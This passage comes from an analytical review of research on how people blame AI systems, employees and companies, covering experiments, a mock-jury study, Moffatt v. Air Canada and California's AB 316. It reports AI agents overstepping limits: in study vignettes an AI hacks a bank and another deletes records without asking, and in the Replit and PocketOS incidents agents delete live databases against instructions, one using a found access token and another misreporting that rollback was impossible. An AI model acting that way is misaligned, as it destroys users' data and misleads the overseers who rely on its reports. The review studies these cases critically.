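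Mello and colleagues' participants who blamed the AI more tended to blame the company less. Even if they rated each party separately, this correlation only compares people with one another, so it doesn't show that making the assistant seem human caused anyone to blame the company less.

Mello and colleagues conclude that companies have a perverse incentive to make their products human-like, because this wins trust and deflects blame. Human-like design may not win trust everywhere. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) found that it led people to see an AI as more human, but that its effects on trust differed between countries. The evidence that it deflects blame is weaker than the correlation suggests. Among the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), seeing an AI system as human-like was only weakly linked to blaming it.

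### "Robot" and "machine"

Dawtry and Callan tested whether a device's label affects blame for the same accident. They wrote 24 short accident reports, each in two versions. In one report, a sharp metal rod impales a car worker in the shoulder while a device is moving the rod along the production line. One version calls the device "an autonomous fabrication robot" and the other calls it "a fabrication machine". Neither version describes the device making a choice.

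The 145 participants in the first study blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines on a seven-point scale. They also credited the robots with more agency, which accounted for roughly half of the difference in blame. They blamed the human safety manager equally in both versions. In a second study, with 143 people, the difference in blame between robots and machines was similar, at 0.35 points.

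These experiments don't test human-likeness alone, because calling a robot "autonomous" tells participants that it acts by itself. The second study suggests that independence mattered more. Participants in that study also rated whether the device could feel anything, and they gave robots and machines equally low ratings, near the bottom of the scale, so people can evidently blame a thing more without thinking that it has feelings.

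Dawtry and Callan varied the robot's abilities more directly in a third study. Their 282 participants read about an armed, two-legged military robot that fired during a raid, after which a girl died. In one version, the robot had better sensors, planned better and needed less human oversight. Participants rated the more capable robot's blame at 3.5 out of 7 and the simpler one's at 2.9. The officer's rating was 5.0 in both versions, and the operator's hardly changed.

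Grammar seems to affect blame less than a label does. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. The other version described Dr. A.I. as something the company had built, which had generated a recommendation. Students assigned the AI an average responsibility of 50 out of 100 in the first version and 49 in the second.

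Students with little experience of AI did hold Dr. A.I. more responsible when it was the subject of the sentence, perhaps because they had no other idea of how it worked. The results for the company are harder to interpret, because the statistical analysis found that the agent-like wording reduced the responsibility assigned to it, but its average rating was slightly higher with that wording, at 72 against 69.

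### A request for money

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, concentrated on independence. In their story, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. The hack follows a conversation with a user, Henry Brown, who wants money for a political campaign. About 160 people each read one of three versions:

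- **The user sets the goal and the means:** Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
- **The AI chooses the means:** Brown asks it to "generate money quickly", and it decides that hacking is the best way.
- **The AI also chooses the goal:** Brown tells the AI about his political plans and his need for funds. It infers that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank.

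Participants rated the blame of the AI and Brown on separate scales from 0 to 100. When Brown ordered the hack, they gave the AI 47 and Brown 87. When the AI chose the means, they gave it 74 and Brown 50. When it also chose the goal, the ratings barely changed, at 73 and 49.

The AI breaks into the same accounts in every version, so its 27 extra points of blame must come from what led up to the hack. Its blame seems to depend on whether it acted independently, not how independently, because the AI that developed its own ambition got no more blame than the one that took a vague request too far. But the first two versions also differ in who chose to commit a crime. Brown did in the first but was only careless in the second, so we would expect his blame to fall for that reason alone. A cleaner test would have Brown order a robbery in both versions and let the AI choose the method in only one.

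Brown's 49 points in the last version are odd, since he only talked about his plans. Participants may have wanted to blame a human for such a large theft, and Brown was the only one they could rate.

### Swapping the roles

Another 160 people read versions in which the AI gives the instruction and a human carries it out. The table shows the average blame in these and the original stories.

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
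|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Following orders is a much better excuse for an AI than for a person. The human got 87 points whether he gave the criminal order or obeyed it, while the obedient AI got only 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse. If so, the gap could shrink as people get used to AI systems that refuse harmful requests, because an AI that could have refused has a weaker excuse for obeying.

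The AI received only 26 points for its vague request for money, while the human who made the same request received 50. One explanation is that people think a request to an AI causes the AI to act, whereas a person who robs a bank after a chat with an AI could have thought of the robbery himself.

Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the original stories. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both. The AI's ratings hardly changed, but Brown's fell, especially in the story where the AI chose to hack. This is surprising because that story now also had him leave the AI unsupervised, which gave participants more reason to blame him.

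Carro and Lagnado infer that adding a human affects only how people judge other humans. Their final study makes this doubtful. It added no humans but split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and Brown's blame still fell from 50 to 28 in the version where the AI chose the means. Perhaps any additional party makes the existing human's part look smaller, even when participants rate everyone separately. If so, a company might reduce its own blame by describing its agent as several components, though nobody has tested this with a company.

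They also say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts by itself. That would count against a prediction that people would stop blaming anyone, but Matthias and Sparrow were asking whom it would be *fair* to blame, and a survey can't settle that. People may blame someone who did very little, as with Brown's 49 points for discussing his campaign.

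### An assistant that only gives warnings

Most of these systems did something harmful themselves. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked whether people would still blame an AI that only gave advice. They described a driver with an AI assistant that could warn of danger, either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. They varied whether the assistant was on and whether the car crashed. The 746 participants rated how far they agreed that each party was responsible, from −100 to 100.

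People gave the AI assistant far more credit for an avoided crash than blame for a crash. After a crash, the AI's rating was 47 points higher if it had been on than if it had been off, and the driver's was 28 points lower. Even then, the driver's rating was still 68 points higher than the AI's. When the car avoided the crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher if it had been on, which made it about the same as the driver's.

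The voice made no difference. An assistant that speaks seems much more like a person than a shaking steering wheel does, so the result suggests that human-likeness has little effect in a case like this. A fuller character like Tay's might still have an effect.

Another 194 people read the crash stories with an ordinary warning device and no mention of AI. Switching the device on didn't significantly change how much responsibility they assigned to anyone. This control study had only half as many participants as the matching part of the main one, so it could have missed a small effect, but probably not a shift of 47 points. Participants described both devices as tools, but calling one of them "AI" seems to have been enough for people to hold it partly responsible.

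### Why the results conflict

Participants gave the AI 8% of the responsibility in Joo's first study and 74 points out of 100 in one of Carro and Lagnado's. A large part of that difference must come from the method. Joo's participants divided a fixed total, so any points they gave the AI left fewer for a programmer, a company or a government, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants could give everyone 100 points. The only human they were asked to rate at first was a man who had asked for money.

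The results also depend on what researchers compare the AI with. In *Guilty artificial minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) described a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. People blamed the robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. This is compatible with Dawtry and Callan's finding that people blame robots more than machines, because the comparisons differ. A claim that people blame robots "more" or "less" is therefore of little use unless it includes the comparison.

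Readers of a vignette are usually told who did what, but after a real failure people often have to work this out. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 people in Japan played a game for money with a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose whether to ask for more or give way. If only one asked for more, that player won 100 yen and the other 20. If both did, both lost 10, and if neither did, they won nothing. The partners' choices followed a random order. Participants were falsely told that players usually won 500 yen, which ensured that they would all be disappointed.

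Participants then rated who had caused their poor result and, separately, who was responsible for it. On average, they rated the three partners alike. But the more they thought the robot could plan, the less they saw it as the cause, perhaps because they doubted that such a clever robot had made the mistake. Those who thought it could feel held it more responsible. Dawtry and Callan found nearly the reverse, in that a perceived ability to plan increased blame and a perceived ability to feel had no clear effect. Kawai and colleagues' sample is small for this kind of analysis, but their result suggests that an impressive AI system might escape blame when nobody knows what went wrong, which was not the case with the storage agent because it admitted fault.

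Their game is also unusual in that participants had something to lose. People lose nothing by giving 74 points to an imaginary hacker, and they might react differently if their own savings had disappeared. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie lied about the score in a scavenger hunt, which cost students a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of cheating. About 65% of the 40 students said it was at least somewhat morally accountable. Losing $20 is less serious than losing a client's business records, but the students were reacting to a real loss and were annoyed by it.

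These differences in method don't show whether human-likeness or independence matters more. Carro and Lagnado found much larger changes in ratings than names and hobbies produced, but they used a different story and rating scale. Researchers could settle the question by using one story and separately varying whether the AI has a personality and whether it obeys an order or chooses for itself.

### What people mean by blaming an AI

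Someone who blames an AI system may mean only that it caused harm or didn't work properly, as a driver might blame failed brakes for a crash. Or they may mean that it did wrong and ought to have known better, which is moral blame.

Many of the rating scales don't separate these meanings. In their first two studies, Dawtry and Callan calculated blame by averaging three ratings: whether the device caused the accident, was morally responsible, and was blameworthy. A participant who fully agreed with the first statement and fully rejected the other two would produce a blame score of 3 out of 7 without morally blaming the device at all. In the second of Joo's studies, participants rated how far the AI was "at fault", a phrase that can also describe a faulty brake. Joo acknowledges that "responsibility" can cover causation, wrongdoing, foresight and intention.

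The third study on the military robot left out the question about cause but kept those about moral responsibility and blameworthiness. Ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.79 for the officer, so people treated them as nearly the same question, but only 0.44 for the robot. This suggests that participants understood the two questions differently when they were about the robot, and some must have accepted one of the descriptions while resisting the other.

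Still, malfunction can't fully explain why people blame an AI. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, proposed that people blame an AI because they think it can have a guilty state of mind, and tested the idea with a system that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Some of the explanations that Carro and Lagnado's participants gave for their ratings fit this proposal. In the first study, 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foresight, and 18% mentioned breaking a norm. People don't attribute foresight to faulty brakes. But the story had told participants that the AI analysed its options and decided "autonomously", so they may partly have been repeating it.

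An average can also hide disagreement about whether blaming an AI makes sense. The most common responsibility rating for Dr. A.I. was 0, followed by 50 and 100, so the average of 49 describes few students well. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found a similar division. People who thought that AI systems weren't suitable targets of blame didn't blame them, while the others blamed them as much as anyone else. An experiment that raises the average might be making people angrier with the AI or persuading a few more of them that blaming an AI makes sense.

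Asking about feelings could help researchers distinguish moral blame from other kinds, since Strawson thought we resent people for the ill will they show. Joo's profile of Tay made people blame the AI more without affecting how much they liked it, trusted it or felt threatened by it, which doesn't sound much like resentment. The students who argued with Robovie come closer to resentment. Researchers could also ask participants what should happen to the system next. Someone who thinks it malfunctioned will want an engineer to repair it, but demanding an apology makes sense only if they think it did wrong.

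Even if every participant sincerely held an AI system morally to blame, that would not show that the system is a moral agent, just as seeing fear in Heider and Simmel's triangles didn't show that the triangles felt any. In most cases, the participants in these experiments weren't judging a real system. The bank-hacking AI, for example, is fictional, so everything the participants knew about its decisions came from the researchers who wrote the story.

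## Studies of who takes over the blame

An AI system can't pay damages or serve a sentence. If people give it part of the blame for a harm, someone else has to take over that part, or the victim may get less. Studies by Joo and by Mello and colleagues looked at whether blaming an AI goes with blaming its company less, but didn't ask who should answer for the AI's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* put that question to 199 people in the United States, who played jurors in a lawsuit.

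The researchers first taught participants that a party in such a case is at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories.

One of the stories closely resembles the case of the deleted records. Mr V, who owns an electronics store, shares a web server with Mr U, who owns a restaurant. Mr V manages the server but has ignored two emails recommending a free backup and clear labels. Mr U gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds that the server is full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the files belong to the store, and the loss costs Mr V $100,000. He sues Mr U and the company that developed and deployed the AI.

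Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

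The researchers then told everyone that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

### Fifteen points to reassign

In another of the stories, a novelist emails his unpublished book to a friend, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The system later reproduces long excerpts for other users, and the publisher cancels a $100,000 deal. Three jurors at first divided the blame identically, with 10% for the novelist, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the friend and 15% for the AI, but each then handled the AI's 15% differently.

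The table shows their new answers and the payments that would follow from each if the court reduced the award by the victim's share of the blame and each defendant paid only for its own share.

| What the juror did | Victim | Deployer | User | Most the victim can recover | If the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
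| Kept the others in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

To keep the others in proportion, a juror has to scale up their shares until they add up to 100 again. If $s$ is a party's original share and $a$ is the AI's, the new share is

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{100\,s}{100 - a}$$

For the deployer, that is 4,000 divided by 85, or about 47%.

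The juror in the last row gave the deployer none of the AI's 15 points, cut the deployer's own share by 10 points, and raised the novelist's share from 10% to 25%.

The researchers call it *blame leakage* when the victim or the user ends up with more than a chosen benchmark, allowing for small differences. If the benchmark is that the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31 of these, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. If the benchmark is proportional rescaling, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (Two jurors' answers had given the AI all of the fault, which leaves nothing to rescale.)

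Each benchmark has a legal argument for it. An employer usually must take over an employee's entire share of the fault, so a court that treated the AI like an employee would assign the AI's share to the deployer. But when a person at fault can't pay, American courts that reassign the missing share usually divide it among the others at fault, in proportion to their own shares.

The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that jurors turned against victims and users, because the 73% includes people who only kept the proportions they had started with. Even a juror trying to be fair might have had reason not to blame the deployer. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from two stories in which the deployer, as written, had done nothing to cause the harm. In one, the AI had written a safe diet plan, and the victim damaged his kidneys by adding a fast that his friend had suggested.

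The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault a second time without learning that the AI couldn't bear any. Some jurors might have changed their answers anyway. They are unlikely to have done so because they forgot their earlier answers, which they could see, but they might have reconsidered for other reasons.

### Precautions and payouts

Participants' views of how human-like AI systems are hardly predicted how much fault they assigned to the AI. At the end of the study, they rated the AI systems they use in daily life for agency and experience. These ratings had correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, respectively, with the fault assigned to the AI, and both were compatible with no relationship.

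This challenges Joo's findings less than it seems to, because the ratings were about the participants' own chatbots, not the AI that deleted Mr V's files. Two-thirds of participants also gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about experience, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect.

It did matter whether a party could and should have prevented the harm, which the researchers asked about separately for the victim, the deployer and the user. Among parties who had unintentionally contributed to the harm, one with both the duty and the ability to prevent it should get at least as much fault as one with only one of these or neither. This held in 84% of the relevant comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if each juror's three shares were shuffled at random.

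People therefore seem to blame victims who have neglected a precaution. Mr V had assured Mr U that he would manage the server properly, and once jurors could no longer blame the AI, they assigned Mr V 41% of the fault on average. A client whose only copy is on someone else's computer has made no such promise, though a company's lawyer might still ask why she didn't keep a copy herself.

The researchers also tested whether jurors would shift blame to get the victim more money. Some American states use threshold rules. For instance, a victim who is half at fault may get nothing under one rule, while under another a defendant with most of the fault may have to pay the whole award. Two-thirds of participants learned about a threshold rule and then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed the payouts. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131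 in a group that hadn't learned about the rule.

One juror raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the lowest figure that would make it liable for everything. The juror explained the change by assuming that the deployer had given users reason to think their manuscripts were safe, which was not in the story. None of the jurors who explained why they had crossed a threshold mentioned the money.

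Since such manoeuvres were rare, the researchers propose letting victims collect the whole award from any careless deployer or user. In the last row of the table, the novelist could then get $75,000 from the deployer even if his friend had no money. But he still couldn't recover the 15 points that the juror had moved onto him.

### An AI as a teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on employees working alongside an AI, a situation that didn't appear in the jurors' stories. The experiments had 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. All of them read about a two-member team that processes loans at a bank. An internal investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but doesn't identify which member was at fault. Participants then used a slider to divide the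 responsibility between the two.

In every study, people held the human more responsible when the other team member was an AI than when it was another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, though the top of that range may be 13, since the paper gives two different averages for the same group. The difference was about as large for a filing error that made colleagues work overtime as for falsifying customers' finances.

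Nyilasy and colleagues find this surprising because nothing in the stories pointed to either team member, so they think an even split would have been rational. On the standard view of moral agency, however, an AI can't be morally responsible at all. Someone who held that view would be more surprised that participants usually gave the AI more than a third of the responsibility. In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI rated their own responsibility at 48, slightly below the middle of the scale. This was high only compared with the 41 reported by people who imagined a human colleague.

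The slider has the same drawback as Joo's fixed total. Any blame participants took off the AI had to go to the employee, because they could not blame the bank for pairing the employee with the AI. So we can't tell whether they thought worse of the employee or only thought that blaming software made little sense.

People seem to hold a human more responsible when the other team member is an AI partly because they see the AI as less free to act. In the second study, participants rated how independently each team member could act. Perceived autonomy accounted for less than half of the average rise in the human's responsibility (5.3 of 12.2 points). In the fourth study, participants rated the other team member's mental abilities, including telling right from wrong and understanding how others feel. They rated the AI much lower than a human colleague, but these ratings didn't predict how they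 divided the responsibility.

The evidence about autonomy would be stronger if the researchers had varied autonomy instead of asking about it after participants had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just blamed the employee might have described her as more independent to be consistent. The researchers also didn't preregister the studies by publicly committing to their predictions and analyses beforehand. That leaves more room for chance findings, though an effect that appears in four separate samples is unlikely to be only chance.

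Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI much more when it chose to commit a crime on its own than when a user ordered it to. If the AI's autonomy explains the difference, an employee's share of the blame should fall when her AI teammate has wide authority and clearly uses it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing this but haven't done so.

### One's own mistakes

In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Bocian and Dong (2024) report that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. This seems to contradict the finding by Nyilasy and colleagues that participants took on more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI.

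Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study suggests how both could be right. Half of its participants imagined being on the team, and the other half read about an employee called Jo. The table shows how much responsibility participants assigned to themselves or to Jo.

| Whose responsibility | Human teammate | AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 45 | 56 |
| Jo's | 55 | 64 |

People assigned less responsibility to themselves than to Jo, by about 10 points with a human teammate and about 8 with an AI. Working with an AI raised the human's share by a similar amount. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so participants who imagined sharing a mistake with an AI accepted about as much responsibility as observers gave Jo for sharing one with a human colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues nevertheless write as if the AI effect had outweighed self-interest.

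Marketing managers may also feel more responsible when they rely directly on an AI's recommendation than when they rely on a human team that uses AI tools. Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński found this difference when they compared the two groups, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*. The managers who relied directly on the AI were also less willing to make ethically questionable decisions, and people blamed them more when things went badly.

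The university calls this a "bright side" of using AI, and it may be one if it makes managers more careful. But the comparison also changes how many people are involved. A manager who relies on a team can share the blame with colleagues, while a manager who relies only on an AI has no one to share it with. The extra blame might come as much from the absence of colleagues as from the use of AI.

### Who broke the rule

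In Nyilasy and colleagues' stories, nobody knows which team member made the mistake. When people do know, they seem to care less about whether the culprit is human. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants, who read about humans and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed an agent that violated a norm more than one that followed a norm, and it made no difference whether the violator was human or machine. In the third study, blaming one agent more also reduced blame for the other.

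Being human seems to matter again when the person and the machine are both at fault. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people answered questions about accidents where a human driver and an intelligent car shared the driving and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the drivers more than the cars. People therefore mostly follow the facts when these identify a single culprit, but tend to blame the human when the facts are missing or implicate both.

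This gives an employer and an employee different reasons to care about records. If a log shows that the storage agent chose the folder and that a manager gave it permission to delete client files, the employee who typed the request has a good defence. Without a log, people know only that she was working with an AI and that something went wrong. In their studies, though, Meier and colleagues supplied the norms as well as the facts. After a real failure, people may disagree about whether the agent was supposed to check for a backup or its user was supposed to tell it to.

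### An employee called Alex-3

A company can influence who gets the blame by what it calls its software. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented an AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. The accountability they assigned to individuals for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8.

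The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* adds that the comparison was between an AI team member called Alex-3 and an unnamed AI tool. It attributes the shift in accountability to one group of the managers who reviewed Alex-3's work, and says that this group also monitored the work less. In an interview, another manager said that when his organisation's AI agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" That question is reasonable if an engineer is going to look for the cause, as long as someone also asks who was supposed to be checking Kevin's work.

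This result is compatible with the finding that people blame a human *more* when the teammate is an AI, because the studies use different comparisons. Kropp and colleagues compare an AI that has a job title with an AI that doesn't, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI with a human colleague. Both results would make sense if people assign more of the blame to an AI "employee" than to a tool, but less than to a person. A company that replaces one of two colleagues with an AI may therefore leave the remaining colleague with more of the blame, even if it gives the AI a name.

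The drop in the number of errors people catch may be the more serious problem. A manager who trusts Alex-3 as she would a colleague is less likely to notice that it is about to delete something important, whoever takes the blame afterwards.

### The person sitting in front of the customer

All of these experiments ask people to imagine a failure or to review documents for a study. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, instead interviewed 16 people who used AI systems in their actual jobs. They found three different arrangements:

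- **Assistant:** Six doctors used AI to suggest diagnoses or flag anomalies, but made the final decision themselves and were accountable for it.
- **Arbiter:** Five bank workers had to explain to customers why an AI system had approved or refused their loans.
- **Manager:** Five people, from restaurant crew members to a recruiting director, worked under schedules or recommendations from an AI that their employers expected them to follow.

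Only the bank workers regularly had to answer for decisions the AI had made. One said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell the other that he didn't know and was sorry. Two branch managers knew of bankruptcies that had followed medical problems or natural disasters, but the system gave them little opportunity to take these circumstances into account.

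Lee and colleagues call this an *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which a worker stays accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI. The bankers in the study are in the same position as the banker in Coeckelbergh's example, who can't explain a refusal that her software recommended. The bankers in the study wanted information they could pass on, such as which changes would get a customer's application approved.

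The people whose work an AI managed could follow its recommendation without giving a reason, but had to justify departing from it. The recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". This makes it safer for an employee to follow a bad recommendation than to overrule it, which defeats much of the purpose of having a human check the AI.

Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist but not how common they are. Lee and colleagues also didn't interview customers, so we don't know whether those who asked the bankers to explain a refusal blamed the bankers for it. If they did, the bankers were moral crumple zones, Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

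A longer study suggests that workers sometimes put themselves in that position. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes research that followed a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. The bank's loan officers couldn't override the AI system, and the system's explanations often made little sense to them. For example, it might report an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

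The officers hid the AI's role from customers instead of saying that it had made the decision and that they didn't understand why. They were afraid of no longer seeming like experts. They gave familiar reasons for a refusal, such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits due to inflation, even when the AI's decision wasn't based on them. Many customers noticed that the explanations didn't fit their finances, and some moved to another bank.

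This is bad for accountability even though a person was willing to give an explanation, because the explanation was false and came from someone who hadn't made the decision. The customer might have spent a year improving her credit history when the system had refused her for some other reason.

Staff whose reputation depends less on their own judgement may find it easier to blame the machine. In *AI as A Scapegoat*, Chen, Yang and Fu (2025) use records from a Chinese company that used a chatbot alongside human customer service workers on the shopping platform Taobao. They examine how workers' attempts to shift blame onto the chatbot affect customers' ratings and purchases.

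Simply comparing conversations where workers did and didn't blame the chatbot would be misleading, since workers are probably more likely to blame it when the customer is already angry. Chen and colleagues therefore use an *instrumental variable*, something that changes how likely a worker is to shift blame but affects the customer in no other way. Their project summary describes this method but gives no results, so it isn't yet evidence that the tactic works. It does suggest that people blame AI in real workplaces as well as in research studies.

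### The employee and her employer

Suppose the client with the deleted records complains to the company, which says that the employee was working with the storage agent and should have supervised it. If the client knows nothing else, she may well accept this, since people tend to blame the human when it is unclear who made the mistake. The employee could show the client the log, but the employee might not have access to it, and like the loan officers, she might not want to admit that she didn't know what the agent was doing. If everyone at the company calls the agent "Alex", she could also say that "Alex" did it.

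We don't know how the client would divide the blame between the employee and the company, because none of these experiments let people blame both. The mock jurors could blame a company but not one of its workers, and Nyilasy and colleagues gave participants the option of blaming a worker but not the bank. An experiment that offered both options, with an agent that clearly chose its own means, could test whether a company reduces its share of the blame by naming an employee as the agent's supervisor. Telling some participants that the employee had no power to stop the agent could also show whether people would blame her anyway.

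## Court cases, statutes and incidents involving AI systems

People in an experiment can give an AI system part of the blame without anyone losing money. A court awarding damages has to order somebody to pay, and it can't order the AI system to, because the system isn't a legal person. A company can still argue that the AI system, rather than the company, caused the harm. Air Canada made a similar argument in a dispute over a plane ticket.

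### A chatbot's promise

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel.

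Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the discount within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which published its decision as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his reading of the airline's argument, though people often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was only part of the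 website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

To win, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this led to a loss. None of these elements concerns what the chatbot intended or understood. The airline told Rivers nothing about how its chatbot worked, and he didn't need to know. It also didn't explain why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, which he did want to know.

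He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. (The two fares in his decision add up to ten dollars more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to an ordinary human error.)

The airline's argument would probably have failed even if a person had typed the reply, since companies are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the chatbot was a moral agent, and it isn't evidence either way. It is better evidence about accountability, because the airline had to justify its conduct to a forum, the forum judged that conduct, and the airline had to pay, which meets Bovens's full definition.

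But this was an easy case, because the chatbot was wrong about the airline's own policy and the airline relied on contract terms that it never submitted. A company would have more arguments available if its agent did something nobody had anticipated.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, the business of the software investor Jason Lemkin. The agent wasn't supposed to change anything at the time because a code freeze was in place. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". According to SFist (2025), the agent also wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show Lemkin all proposed changes first.

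The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered it anyway (Fortune, 2025). The confession got most of the attention, but the mistaken statement about the rollback could have done more damage, because Lemkin might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, offered a refund and said that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit then separated customers' development databases from their live ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes limit the damage the agent can do, but they would not make it less likely to "panic", if that word describes anything in the agent.

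In April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production data using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The founder reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026) that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. The agent evidently had access to those rules when it broke them, so written instructions were a poor substitute for a token that couldn't delete anything.

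Crane didn't accept the confession as an answer and blamed "systemic failures" at two of his suppliers. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that PocketOS had itself let the agent work with access to live infrastructure. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the disruption lasted about 30 hours and that the data has since been restored.

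Finding someone to answer for the Replit deletion was easier than for the PocketOS deletion, which involved four companies, because Replit made the agent and could also change how its platform handled databases. Both stories rest largely on angry customers' online posts, so they aren't neutral accounts of who was at fault. They do show that an agent's admission of guilt needn't end the matter, since Lemkin and Crane both then made demands of the people behind the software.

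### The defence that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The legislature passed this rule as Assembly Bill 316, and it is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

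In *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the defence that the bill would bar as theoretical. It said that nobody appeared to have used the defence in California and doubted that it would succeed. The committee quoted Rivers's decision at length and presented the bill as a way to write into law what he had called obvious.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would stop companies from arguing that they couldn't have foreseen a harm, and so make them liable for anything their AI did. The committee replied that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. The final text, amended in September 2025, expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

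That largely answers TechNet's objection, but it also makes the rule weaker than it sounds. Suppose the client with the deleted records sues the company in California. The company can't argue that the agent chose the folder by itself, but it can argue that no careful company would have expected that choice, which is close to what the manufacturer says in Matthias's example of the lifts. Another Assembly committee had hoped the bill would stop defendants from arguing that their AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text does so only in part.

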